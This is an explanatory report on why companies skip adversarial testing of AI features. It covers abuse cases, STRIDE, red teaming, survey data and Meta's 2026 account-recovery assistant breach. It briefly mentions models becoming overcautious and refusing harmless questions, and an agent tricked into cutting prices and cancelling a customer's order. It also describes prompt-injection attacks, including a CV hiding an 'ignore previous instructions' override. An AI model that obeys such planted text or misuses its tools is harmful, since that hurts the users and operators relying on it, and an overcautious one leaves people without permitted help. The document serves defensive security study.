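# Why adversarial testing of AI features is skipped under commercial pressure

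## What adversarial testing of an AI feature involves

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or do harm, as a hostile or abusive user would, to find its weaknesses. Security specialists have tested ordinary software this way for decades. The practice is now relevant to many more companies because they are adding AI features to their products. An AI feature is a function that relies on an AI model, such as a support chatbot or an image editor. Some companies have released these features without first asking how a stranger might abuse them. The usual explanation is commercial pressure, meaning any business reason to release sooner or spend less on testing, such as a rival's launch, a deadline, a growth target or cost. Whether that explanation is right depends partly on what the skipped testing would have involved.

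Adversarial testing tries to make a feature do something it shouldn't. Most software testing is functional, which means it checks that a feature does what its designers intended. If a shop adds a chatbot that answers questions about orders, a functional tester asks where a parcel is and checks the answer, while an adversarial tester tries to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Functional tests can miss this problem, because a chatbot that answers every parcel question correctly can still reveal addresses.

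Adversarial testers also need different test data. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* explains that developers choose inputs for an ordinary evaluation that resemble what real users will send, while for an adversarial test they choose inputs likely to cause trouble, including rare ones and ones that look innocent. Google adds that the results can inform the decision whether to launch, since they show which risks remain despite the safeguards. Some companies make that decision in a launch review, where reviewers can delay a feature's release until it passes.

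### Abuse cases, threat models and red teams

Some of the work needs no running software. Designers have long written use cases, which are short descriptions of how someone uses a system, such as a customer checking a balance at a cash machine. In 1999 McDermott and Fox adapted the idea in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. Their abuse case describes a complete interaction that ends in harm to the system, someone using it or anyone else with a stake in it. An intruder obtaining a secret key does not count as an abuse case unless the intruder goes on to cause harm, such as by posting the key on a public website. They also wanted abusers described in more detail than users are in use cases, including their skills, resources and long-term aims. For a university computer lab, they described one abuser who breaks into systems to show off and another who works in espionage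 and terrorism.

Sindre and Opdahl (2000), in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, proposed nearly the same tool, which they called a misuse case. Their follow-up, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, explains why it is needed. People who commission software seldom state security requirements. They worry about what should not happen, but use cases have no place to record those worries. Sindre and Opdahl advised teams to write the ordinary use cases first and then look for ways an attacker could exploit the same functions, because many attacks require only those functions. All of this early work dealt with ordinary software, but the method is easy to apply to AI features. For example, a one-line abuse case could be "a customer talks the chatbot into revealing a stranger's address."

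Threat modelling is a broader, structured analysis of a design that lists what could be attacked, by whom and how, and what to do about it. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what needs protecting, mapping every point where untrusted data enters, and writing down what the system must never do. The best-known method is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and an analyst checks each part of a design against all six.

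STRIDE predates today's AI, and several researchers have adapted it. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) matched each category to a failure of AI systems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies the categories to apps built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies them to AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

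| Threat | Meaning | Example with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | An attacker steals a user's login token and sends requests to the app as that user | *LLM in the Middle* |
| Tampering | Altering data or code without permission | An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misclassifies certain inputs | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
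| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Someone switches off the logs, and nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | An attacker queries a medical model repeatedly and reconstructs patient data | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | An attacker sends inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
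| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers nobody granted | An agent spends more than its assigned budget | *Who is the 'I' in AI?* |

STRIDE is an imperfect fit for AI features. A paying customer might ask an image editor for a humiliating fake picture of a neighbour and get it, without impersonating anyone, altering data or stealing anything. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz would count the request as elevation of privilege if it got round the model's safety rules, but that category doesn't apply if the product has no rule against such pictures. An abuse case catches the problem immediately because it starts from the harm, in this case to the neighbour. A team that runs only a STRIDE analysis could miss it in good faith.

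Red teaming is adversarial testing by people, or automated tools, assigned to play the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which has existed since 2018. The team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice, because a product can cause harm without anyone intending it.

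People disagree about what "red teaming" covers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as one part of general software testing and limits the term to third-party evaluation. Majumdar and colleagues want a much broader process that starts before development, by asking whether the product needs AI at all. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice, found its meaning unsettled, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can therefore truthfully announce that it red-teamed a feature after doing any of several very different things.

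### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a widely discussed attack on AI features. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, so that the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI system to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model reads that text along with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

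The weakness arises because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as a single stream. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks a complete fix may never come. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, an organisation that publishes rankings of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

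Models have become much harder to fool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust. But a failure rate of a few per cent still leaves a product poorly protected against an attacker who can send it a thousand emails.

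### Why AI features are harder to test than ordinary code

A tester can list the ways to get a date wrong on a web form, but not everything someone might send a chatbot, which accepts any text in any language and often pictures too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that reads text and images, it usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they laid the same kind of request over a picture. David C notes that filters for known attack phrases help little, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

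Unlike ordinary software, generative AI may also give different results for the same input, so testers have to repeat each test, as Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* advises. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an attack that works one time in 200, a tester has only a 39% chance of seeing it work in 100 attempts, and needs about 600 to reach 95%. Microsoft points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users worldwide. A tester would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

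A team also can't complete adversarial testing by building a large enough set of tests. The best evidence comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents then read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The number of successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, when it would have levelled off if participants had been running out of attacks.

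Two things weaken that result. Participants could see the agent's conversation before attacking, which real attackers rarely can, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks. The researchers also removed only exact duplicates, so one trick in fifty wordings could count fifty times. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger number of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. The steady rise therefore shows that attackers did not run out of successful wordings, but they may not have kept finding new weaknesses.

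Fixed tests also become outdated. The organisers designed the competition to recur with new scenarios and newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, lists rounds up to August 2026. How much a test finds also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company tested against its older GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same competition. Human attackers broke the model in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so human testing alone would have missed most of the failures that GPT-Red found.

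Permissions cause a different problem. A customer of the imaginary shop cannot open other people's orders, but the chatbot may be able to, because it needs access to the order system. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an attacker can get it to use powers the attacker lacks. OpenAI demonstrated the problem on an AI-run vending machine in its own office, where GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The agent had the authority to do both, so a functional test of price changes or cancellations would have found nothing wrong. David C suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and asking whether the company could accept that.

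### Four ways testing goes missing

A feature can reach the public untested because nobody thinks of how it could be abused, because somebody does but gets no time to test for it, because somebody reports the risk and is overruled, or because the company leaves testing until after release. Each of these failures calls for a different remedy.

A team that has never heard of prompt injection will not test for it, however much time it has. David C reports that even experienced web developers often misunderstand the attack. Teams can therefore skip this testing without any commercial pressure. McDermott and Fox did see an indirect link in 1999, observing that market forces were pushing programmers with no security training to build software that required it. Training might help, and so might a security champion, a member of the development team who takes on security duties and links the team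 to the security staff.

Commercial pressure most directly reduces the time available for testing. OpenAI acknowledges that human red teaming is slow, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Microsoft had too many new AI products for fully manual testing to be practical. Both companies have specialist teams and automated tools, while a smaller firm with a launch date may have only one engineer available to test for an afternoon.

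A warning can be overruled only if someone has done the testing that produced it. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them, so an accurate warning can still lead to no change. Microsoft describes one way this happens. When managers multiply the severity of a harm by its low likelihood, the small result creates pressure to dismiss the harm as "unlikely". Overruling a warning is not always a mistake, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds. When a risk is left unaddressed, the important questions are who made that decision and what they knew.

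Testing after release is harder to judge, because some of it is good practice. OpenAI's attack on the vending machine targeted a working system, and Gray Swan runs a public contest with prizes for breaking AI agents already in use. Such tests find problems that no laboratory copy would reveal. But if a company did no testing before release, testing afterward becomes a way of skipping the work, because customers bear the risk while the company learns.

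One launch can involve several of these failures. It is hard to tell from outside whether a team never thought of the abuse or thought of it but had no time to test for it, since there are no test results in either case. Usually only internal documents or staff testimony can settle the question.

### What counts as a measured effect

A remedy has a measured effect if an outcome, such as the number of vulnerabilities found or the share of attacks blocked, changed compared with a baseline or control group. Hours of training and the number of threat models written measure effort, not outcomes.

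Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence. A researcher might randomly divide developers into two groups, ask one group to write abuse cases, and compare the flaws each group finds. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better to begin with. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers shares some of this strength because both faced the same model and scenarios. However, OpenAI was testing its own tool, and the comparison shows only how many flaws each found.

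Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence, since something else may have changed in between. In a typical case, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a chatbot in a closed test environment with 50 prompts, three times each, and succeeded 80% of the time. After they cleaned the documents it read and marked off outside text from instructions, the success rate fell to 15%. The drop is large, but they had no control group and tested only one small chatbot. The drop also measures the effect of the two repairs, and nobody tested whether a team without the STRIDE-AI method would have chosen the same ones.

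Correlations are weaker evidence still. If companies with security champions have fewer vulnerabilities, the champions may be the cause, or richer companies may be able to afford both champions and better code. Opinion surveys are the weakest evidence of effect, because a developer who says a workshop made the product safer is reporting a belief. Surveys are better suited to finding out why people skipped a test, which vulnerability counts can't show.

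This order ranks methods by how well they separate cause from coincidence, so a highly ranked study may not be relevant. Even a flawless experiment on students doing a two-hour exercise can be weak evidence about a product team three days before a launch.

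## How many organisations test their AI features against abuse

Companies rarely publish what they tested before a launch, so nobody has a reliable count of how many skip adversarial testing. The closest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's annual survey of executives and security leaders, and it covers all kinds of AI tools, including AI features.

### The World Economic Forum's surveys

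The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* found that 37% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". In the 2026 edition, 64% answered yes to the same question.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 2 September to 11 October 2024 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 |
| Qualified respondents | 321 | 804 |
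| Yes | 37% | 64% (40% review periodically, 24% review once) |
| No | 63% | 29% |
| Don't know | No separate figure | 7% |

The Forum's main chart for 2026 counts 36% of respondents as "no", including the 7% who didn't know. The split among those who answered "yes" matters more, because an organisation that reviews a tool only once will miss any attack that people invent afterwards.

A rise of 27 points is too big to be chance, but part of it may come from who answered. The 2026 sample was two and a half times as large, so most of its respondents were new. In the 2025 edition, 31% of small organisations had a process, against 46% of medium-sized and 59% of large ones. If large companies made up more of the 2026 sample, the overall share would have gone up even if no company had changed what it did. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because even a sample made up entirely of large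 companies would have reached only 59% at the 2025 rates. So the share probably did rise, but by an uncertain amount.

The respondents were mostly senior. According to the World Economic Forum, the 804 included 316 chief information security officers, who run an organisation's security, along with 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. Some of the yes answers probably overstate what the organisations do, because a security chief who answers no is admitting a gap in their own work, and a chief executive may not know what the engineers do.

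Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, worked with the World Economic Forum on both editions. The Forum also lists people from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, which sell security products, among the contributors to the 2026 edition. Firms like these gain when companies worry about AI security, so their involvement would be a stronger reason to distrust an alarming figure than to distrust a large improvement.

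### What a "yes" can mean

The bigger problem is that the question asks about a process for assessing security, which need not include any attacks. Sending the supplier a questionnaire about where it stores data would count. The question also covers both the tools an organisation buys and those it builds, so a bank that checks its meeting-transcription software can truthfully answer yes even if nobody has tried to trick the chatbot on its website. The share of organisations that test their own AI features adversarially is therefore probably well below 64%, but the survey doesn't show how far below.

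Even a more specific claim, such as "we red-team our AI", can mean different things. Researchers from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, went to the 2024 Def Con hacker conference to find out what people in the industry meant by it. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the term had become shorthand for typing hostile prompts into a language model. Security specialists traditionally used it to mean breaking into the software and networks around a system. CSET points out that neither test can replace the other. A company might try hundreds of hostile prompts on its chatbot and never check whether a stranger could reach the customer database behind it.

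According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, participants at a workshop on AI testing acknowledged that the field had no best practices.

### Why teams leave it out

The World Economic Forum writes that the market's drive to adopt AI features often outpaces security readiness. Its figures can't confirm this commercial explanation, because they show only how many organisations have a process, not why the others lack one. Interviews are better for finding reasons, though they reach far fewer people.

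Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine learning systems. They spoke to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure these systems and lacked the right tools to do so, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28. Most of the 28 were in fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect more care than usual. The sample had no startups, and the interviews took place before companies began adding today's chatbots to their products.

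*Building Your Own Product Copilot* (Parnin, Soares and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 software engineers, 14 at Microsoft and 12 elsewhere, who were building AI assistants into products. The interviews covered the whole job rather than attacks in particular, so the paper has no count of who skipped adversarial testing. The engineers did say a lot about why testing of any kind was hard.

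Lack of skill comes up in both studies. Only 5 of the 28 organisations in 2020 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The engineers in 2023 described learning as they went, with no authoritative guidance. Some of their inexperience came from how Parnin and colleagues chose their sample. They left out people with extensive machine learning experience because most software engineers don't have it.

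Some organisations knew about the attacks but considered other threats more urgent. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Boenisch and colleagues, whose 72 participants had little awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality took priority. Attitudes have since changed, at least among chief executives, who ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the cyber risks to their organisations in the Forum's 2026 survey, though their security chiefs still didn't put them in the top three.

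It was also unclear who was responsible for testing. Ten of the 28 organisations rented their machine learning from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that the popular free toolkits for building models had already been tested against attack because large companies had released them. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this a mismatch between expectations and reality. As a result, a feature can go untested while everyone involved believes someone else has tested it.

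Cost is another obstacle. One engineer in Parnin and colleagues' study estimated that each automated test cost one or two cents to run. The roughly 600 attempts needed to catch an attack that works one time in 200 would therefore cost $6 to $12, which any company can afford. Catching a one-in-a-million failure would take three million attempts and cost $30,000 to $60,000, not counting the cost of having people read the answers. One engineer had to stop automating tests because of the running costs, and another suspended testing because it was interfering with the live product. These were mostly ordinary quality tests, and a team that can't get money for those seems unlikely to get it for adversarial tests.

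Of the reasons, time is closest to what people usually mean by commercial pressure. One engineer described spending two weeks on a responsible AI assessment, a review of safety and compliance, when other security or privacy reviews took a day or two. Another had to build an automated test of whether the product's content filter caught hate, self-harm, violence and hundreds of subcategories of harm, and treated this as the top priority because "we can't ship until this is done".

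The interviews from 2020 don't fit the commercial explanation very well. The interviewees mostly described ignorance or misplaced trust, which a later launch date would not have fixed. Refusing to assign staff is partly a decision about money, though, and by 2023 engineers were talking openly about cost. Commercial pressure quite possibly matters more once a team knows what it ought to test. Neither study can establish this, because the participants and systems differed between them.

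More recent interviews are less informative about product teams. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red teaming data, including students and academics. These people have already decided that testing matters, so interviewing them is a poor way to learn how often it gets skipped. According to the paper, companies often do their red teaming in confidential settings that outside researchers can't enter, which helps explain why better evidence is scarce.

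### Companies that do test

Some of the trust in providers is justified, because large AI developers do attack their own models. Amazon described one such effort, involving the testing firm Chatterbox Labs, in *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a paper about its Nova models. According to Red Hat, a software company that has since bought Chatterbox, the firm's software takes a prompt and changes it step by step until the model breaks its rules or the software runs out of variations. Chatterbox kept its test prompts secret from the people training the model, who might otherwise have ended up with a model that refused those particular prompts and little else.

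The two companies began testing on early versions of the models, which left time to fix what they found. They learned that more capable models aren't automatically safer, and that a model that behaves well in one kind of use may not behave well in another. They also had to watch for models becoming so cautious that they refused harmless questions about chemistry or military history. Red Hat credits the testing with better refusals and safer long conversations, but it gives no figures and now sells Chatterbox's technology.

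All of this testing covers models, not the products built on them. Suppose a shop builds its order chatbot on a model tested this way. The model may be very good at refusing to explain how to make a weapon, but its developer hasn't checked whether the chatbot will reveal another customer's address, because the developer doesn't know that the shop has connected it to the order system. The cloud customers in the 2020 interviews were relying on their providers for work that providers can only partly do.

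Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 AI products by imitating real attacks on the complete system, which goes further than scoring a model on a standard set of questions. For example, a fixed list of typed questions would have missed the attacks that placed requests over pictures. The count doesn't show what share of Microsoft's AI products were tested this way. Microsoft's experience shows that a rich company can do this work at scale, but it is little evidence of how many companies do.

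### The objection from Def Con

Some hackers think that red teaming achieves much less than companies suggest. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, which the conference's organisers and the University of Chicago published in early 2025, has a section headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Sven Cattell, who ran two public red teaming events at DEF CON, wrote the section's main argument.

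Cattell distinguishes ordinary evaluations, which look for known problems, from red teaming, which is supposed to find problems that nobody has thought of. Cattell argues that AI developers who say they have red-teamed a model have mostly run a set of evaluations and reported the scores. Even a large company can't afford test data for every use of a general-purpose model, and a small team will always overlook something. Developers also describe their models' intended behaviour so poorly that a tester often can't tell whether a strange answer is a flaw.

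Cattell wants something closer to the way the software industry handles ordinary security bugs. Outsiders would report flaws, companies would pay for good reports, and everyone would share a record of what had gone wrong. No public database of flaws in language models existed at the time, according to *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025). Cattell would settle for making any break "expensive and short lived" rather than aiming for an unbreakable system.

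The 2024 event at Def Con was a small trial of the idea. Nearly 500 people took part, and the organisers paid $7,850 in rewards to 48 of them. Participants had to show that a bad answer was statistically likely to recur, so one bad answer wasn't enough. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Cattell thinks some of the participants' tests were better than existing ones, but Cattell organised the event and founded an AI security startup. CSET noted that a team of judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand.

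The hackers were still dissatisfied a year later. University of Chicago Harris (2026) described global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative" when it announced the next edition of the almanack.

A month before the almanack came out, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged the scepticism about red teaming and presented their work on real products as a partial answer to it. Their approach avoids one of Cattell's complaints, because attacking a complete product is different from running evaluations on a model. NIST, the US standards agency, defends public competitions such as the one run by Gray Swan, arguing that human attackers give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. Feffer and Sinha, who warned of "security theater", accept that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private, but outsiders have no way to check this.

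The two sides disagree less than the almanack's language suggests. Gray Swan's competition was much like the one Cattell ran, and Cattell accepts that red teaming can be part of a company's "best efforts" before release, as long as a proper system for reporting flaws follows. The argument is strong against a company that red-teams a model once and calls it safe, but it doesn't justify releasing a feature that nobody has attacked. The first few hours of testing are likely to catch the easiest attacks, which are also the ones that the most people could carry out.

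Cattell's objection also applies less to a typical AI feature than to a general-purpose model. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should and shouldn't do, but a shop can write down in an afternoon what its order chatbot must never do, so its testers know what counts as a failure. They still can't try every possible message, so the shop also needs a way for customers and strangers to report what the testers missed, and someone assigned to read the reports.

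## Meta's account recovery assistant, 2026

In spring 2026, strangers used an AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, possibly as many as 20,225. Meta, which owns Instagram, had launched the assistant to help people who were locked out of their own accounts. More is known about this failure than about most because Meta had to explain it to state officials in the US.

### From announcement to breach

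Meta admitted in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (4 December 2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations". It was testing an AI assistant on Facebook to help people recover accounts, change settings and manage their profiles. A spokesperson described this as the "early stages of testing" with some Facebook users, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. That sounds like a trial with ordinary customers. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had also tried to abuse the assistant.

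On 19 March 2026, Meta extended the assistant to Facebook and Instagram users wherever its general chatbot, Meta AI, was available (Meta, 2026). On Facebook the assistant could now act as well as answer questions, for instance by resetting a password. Meta said these actions would come to Instagram "in the future". It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. Meta promised typical replies in under five seconds and said most people who gave feedback had had a positive experience. That feedback reflects how well the assistant worked for the people using it, but doesn't show whether it stopped people from getting into someone else's account.

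The takeovers began on 17 April, four weeks after the launch, and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's report on the company's filing with Maine's attorney general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains the weakness. People who couldn't log in could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account, so a stranger could give their own address, receive the link, choose a new password and log in.

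The letter calls the tool "High Touch Support" and does not name the Meta AI support assistant. The two are probably the same product, or closely connected, because the hackers' video shows the support assistant.

The attack took very little skill. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a video in which the attacker appears to connect from near the target's home and then asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account. According to Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026), the hackers did nothing of note apart from disguising their location. The attack was closer to a confused deputy, since the assistant could start a password reset that the stranger had no right to. The headline of The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) calls it prompt injection, but the attackers asked openly for what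 they wanted and hid no instructions.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the White House and Space Force accounts. Krebs on Security reports that they also claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

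Instructions for the attack began spreading on Telegram on 31 May, the same day Meta says it discovered the problem. Meta switched the tool off that day and cancelled the reset links already sent through the faulty route. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could get back in. By then, the takeovers had been going on for six weeks. The matching dates suggest that Meta learned of the attack from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring, though the letter doesn't say how it found out.

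The flaw may also be older than the filing implies. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites 404 Media's finding that, according to Telegram messages, the flaw was several months old. Hackers may exaggerate such claims, but the flaw could also have existed for some time before anyone used it heavily.

### How many accounts, and whether two-factor authentication helped

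Meta told Maine that the breach potentially affected 20,225 people, an average of about 450 a day over the six weeks. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted an account if it had no two-factor authentication, someone had reset its password through the tool, and a hacker had probably got in. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone.

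Meta cautions that the true number may be lower than 20,225, because some of the people who reset those passwords may have been the real owners. An owner who had lost an old email account and gave a new address could look just like a thief in Meta's records. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says "at least" 20,225 people, which mistakenly treats the figure as a minimum. But Meta's figure is an upper limit only on probable takeovers, and it leaves out anyone with two-factor authentication whose password a stranger reset without managing to log in.

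Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. The CyberSec Guru said that hackers had bypassed it, and Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete it. Meta wrote in its letter that a stranger could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers behind the video also told viewers that the method failed on accounts protected this way, and their word carries some weight because they had a motive to exaggerate the attack. The confusion may have come from the one-time code that the assistant emailed to the attacker, which resembles a second factor but only confirmed that the attacker could read their own email.

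### The abuse-case analysis a team could have done

A team could have written an abuse case for this feature in perhaps an hour. The first step is to list what needs protecting. Meta's letter lists what an intruder could reach in an Instagram account, including private messages, photos, contact details, date of birth and linked accounts. A team could have added to that list the username, which can be worth a lot of money if it is short, and the trust of the account's followers, who will assume that the owner wrote whatever appears there.

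According to Meta's undated product page *Customer support*, the assistant can reset a password, change contact information and help someone regain access to an account. The page lists these features as available on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram. The combination of password resets and contact changes is especially dangerous because whoever controls the contact address receives the messages meant to prove ownership. The page also offers help to people who are logged out, before Meta knows who they are, so a stranger could ask the assistant to make these changes to someone else's account.

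The team would then ask who might want to misuse those powers. In the detail that McDermott and Fox wanted, a short list might look like this:

| Likely abuser | Aim | Skills and resources | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username reseller | Take a short name and sell it | Patient, will try many accounts | Claimed by hackers, according to Krebs on Security |
| Political hacker | Post propaganda from a famous account | Wants publicity, shares methods | Happened, according to Krebs on Security |
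| Fraudster | Ask the owner's friends for money | Writes convincing messages | Hypothetical |
| Former partner | Read private messages | No technical skill, but knows the owner well | Hypothetical |

Meta could easily have anticipated these people. It already knew that people steal accounts, since it had announced in December that new account hacks were down by more than 30%.

Sindre and Opdahl's method produces the first abuse case almost automatically, by changing the use case "an owner who can't log in asks for access" to "someone who is not the owner asks for access". In a full version, the stranger would go on to do harm by giving a new email address, resetting the password, shutting the owner out and selling the username. A STRIDE analysis should have identified the same abuse case as spoofing.

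The abuse case can also be run as a test. One tester sets up an Instagram account. A second tester, with no connection to that account, asks the assistant for access and gives an email address the account has never used. If a reset link or code arrives at that address, the feature fails. The second tester can then try again while claiming to have lost the old email account, or while appearing to connect from the owner's home town.

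If Meta is right that the cause was a missing check in ordinary code, the code would have made the same mistake every time it ran under the same conditions. Testers probably wouldn't have needed hundreds of attempts to see this attack succeed, and two people could have found the flaw in a few minutes.

Testing would have had to cover the complete system. Developers often replace a sensitive part of a product, such as the account database, with a dummy that always reports success. A test with a dummy would show whether the chatbot replied politely, but not whether the chatbot had sent a stranger a working reset link.

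The control that would have stopped the attack is also simple. The recovery system would refuse to send a link to any address not already on the account. This check belongs in ordinary code outside the language model, because a stranger may be able to persuade a model to skip it. Meta promised a fix of this kind before it relaunched the tool.

Under strict matching, owners who have lost the email account they signed up with would have to prove their identity another way, and they are among the people who most need help. Meta already had some options in December, including a selfie video and better recognition of the devices people usually use. It could also have sent a warning to the old address and waited a day before making the change, so that the real owner could object. Any of these steps would have slowed recovery, and Meta was advertising an assistant that typically replied in under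 five seconds. A product team might well have resisted the delay, though there is no evidence that anyone proposed one.

An account recovery tool exists to decide whether the person asking is the account's owner, so a stranger pretending to be the owner should have been at or near the top of any team's list of abuse cases. The right case is easier to pick out after an attack, and a team might have written thirty and run out of time after testing ten, but this one should have been among the first tested.

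### Whether the assistant had too much authority

Meta says in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in "a separate code path". By this account, the assistant passed on a request and another piece of software failed to check it. If so, a plain web form connected to the same software would have had the same flaw, and the AI model had little to do with it. The planned repair fits this explanation, because Meta said it would fix the address check and didn't mention retraining the model.

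Critics thought the assistant should never have had so much power. 404 Media called it an extreme risk to hand critical functions to a chatbot, and reported that people who had lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can persuade and trick AI bots just as they do human support staff. Goldin's warning is reasonable in general, but these attackers hardly had to persuade the assistant, and a human agent using the same faulty software could also have sent the link.

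I would put more weight on a detail in Meta's own letter.

It says that switching off the tool removed the faulty code path from the live product. The path therefore seems to have been in use only because of the tool, so calling the bug "separate" understates the connection. The critics' point about authority holds even if Meta is right about the bug. If the assistant had been able to send links only to addresses already on the account, a missing check elsewhere could not have given strangers access.

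The disagreement matters less for testing than it seems, because a team that followed David C's advice about tool access would have tested the password reset function itself and found the missing check, however easy or hard the chatbot was to trick.

### What is known about Meta's reviews

Meta had been changing how it checked new products for about a year before the takeovers. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, cited internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers previously had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met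 those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents show that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

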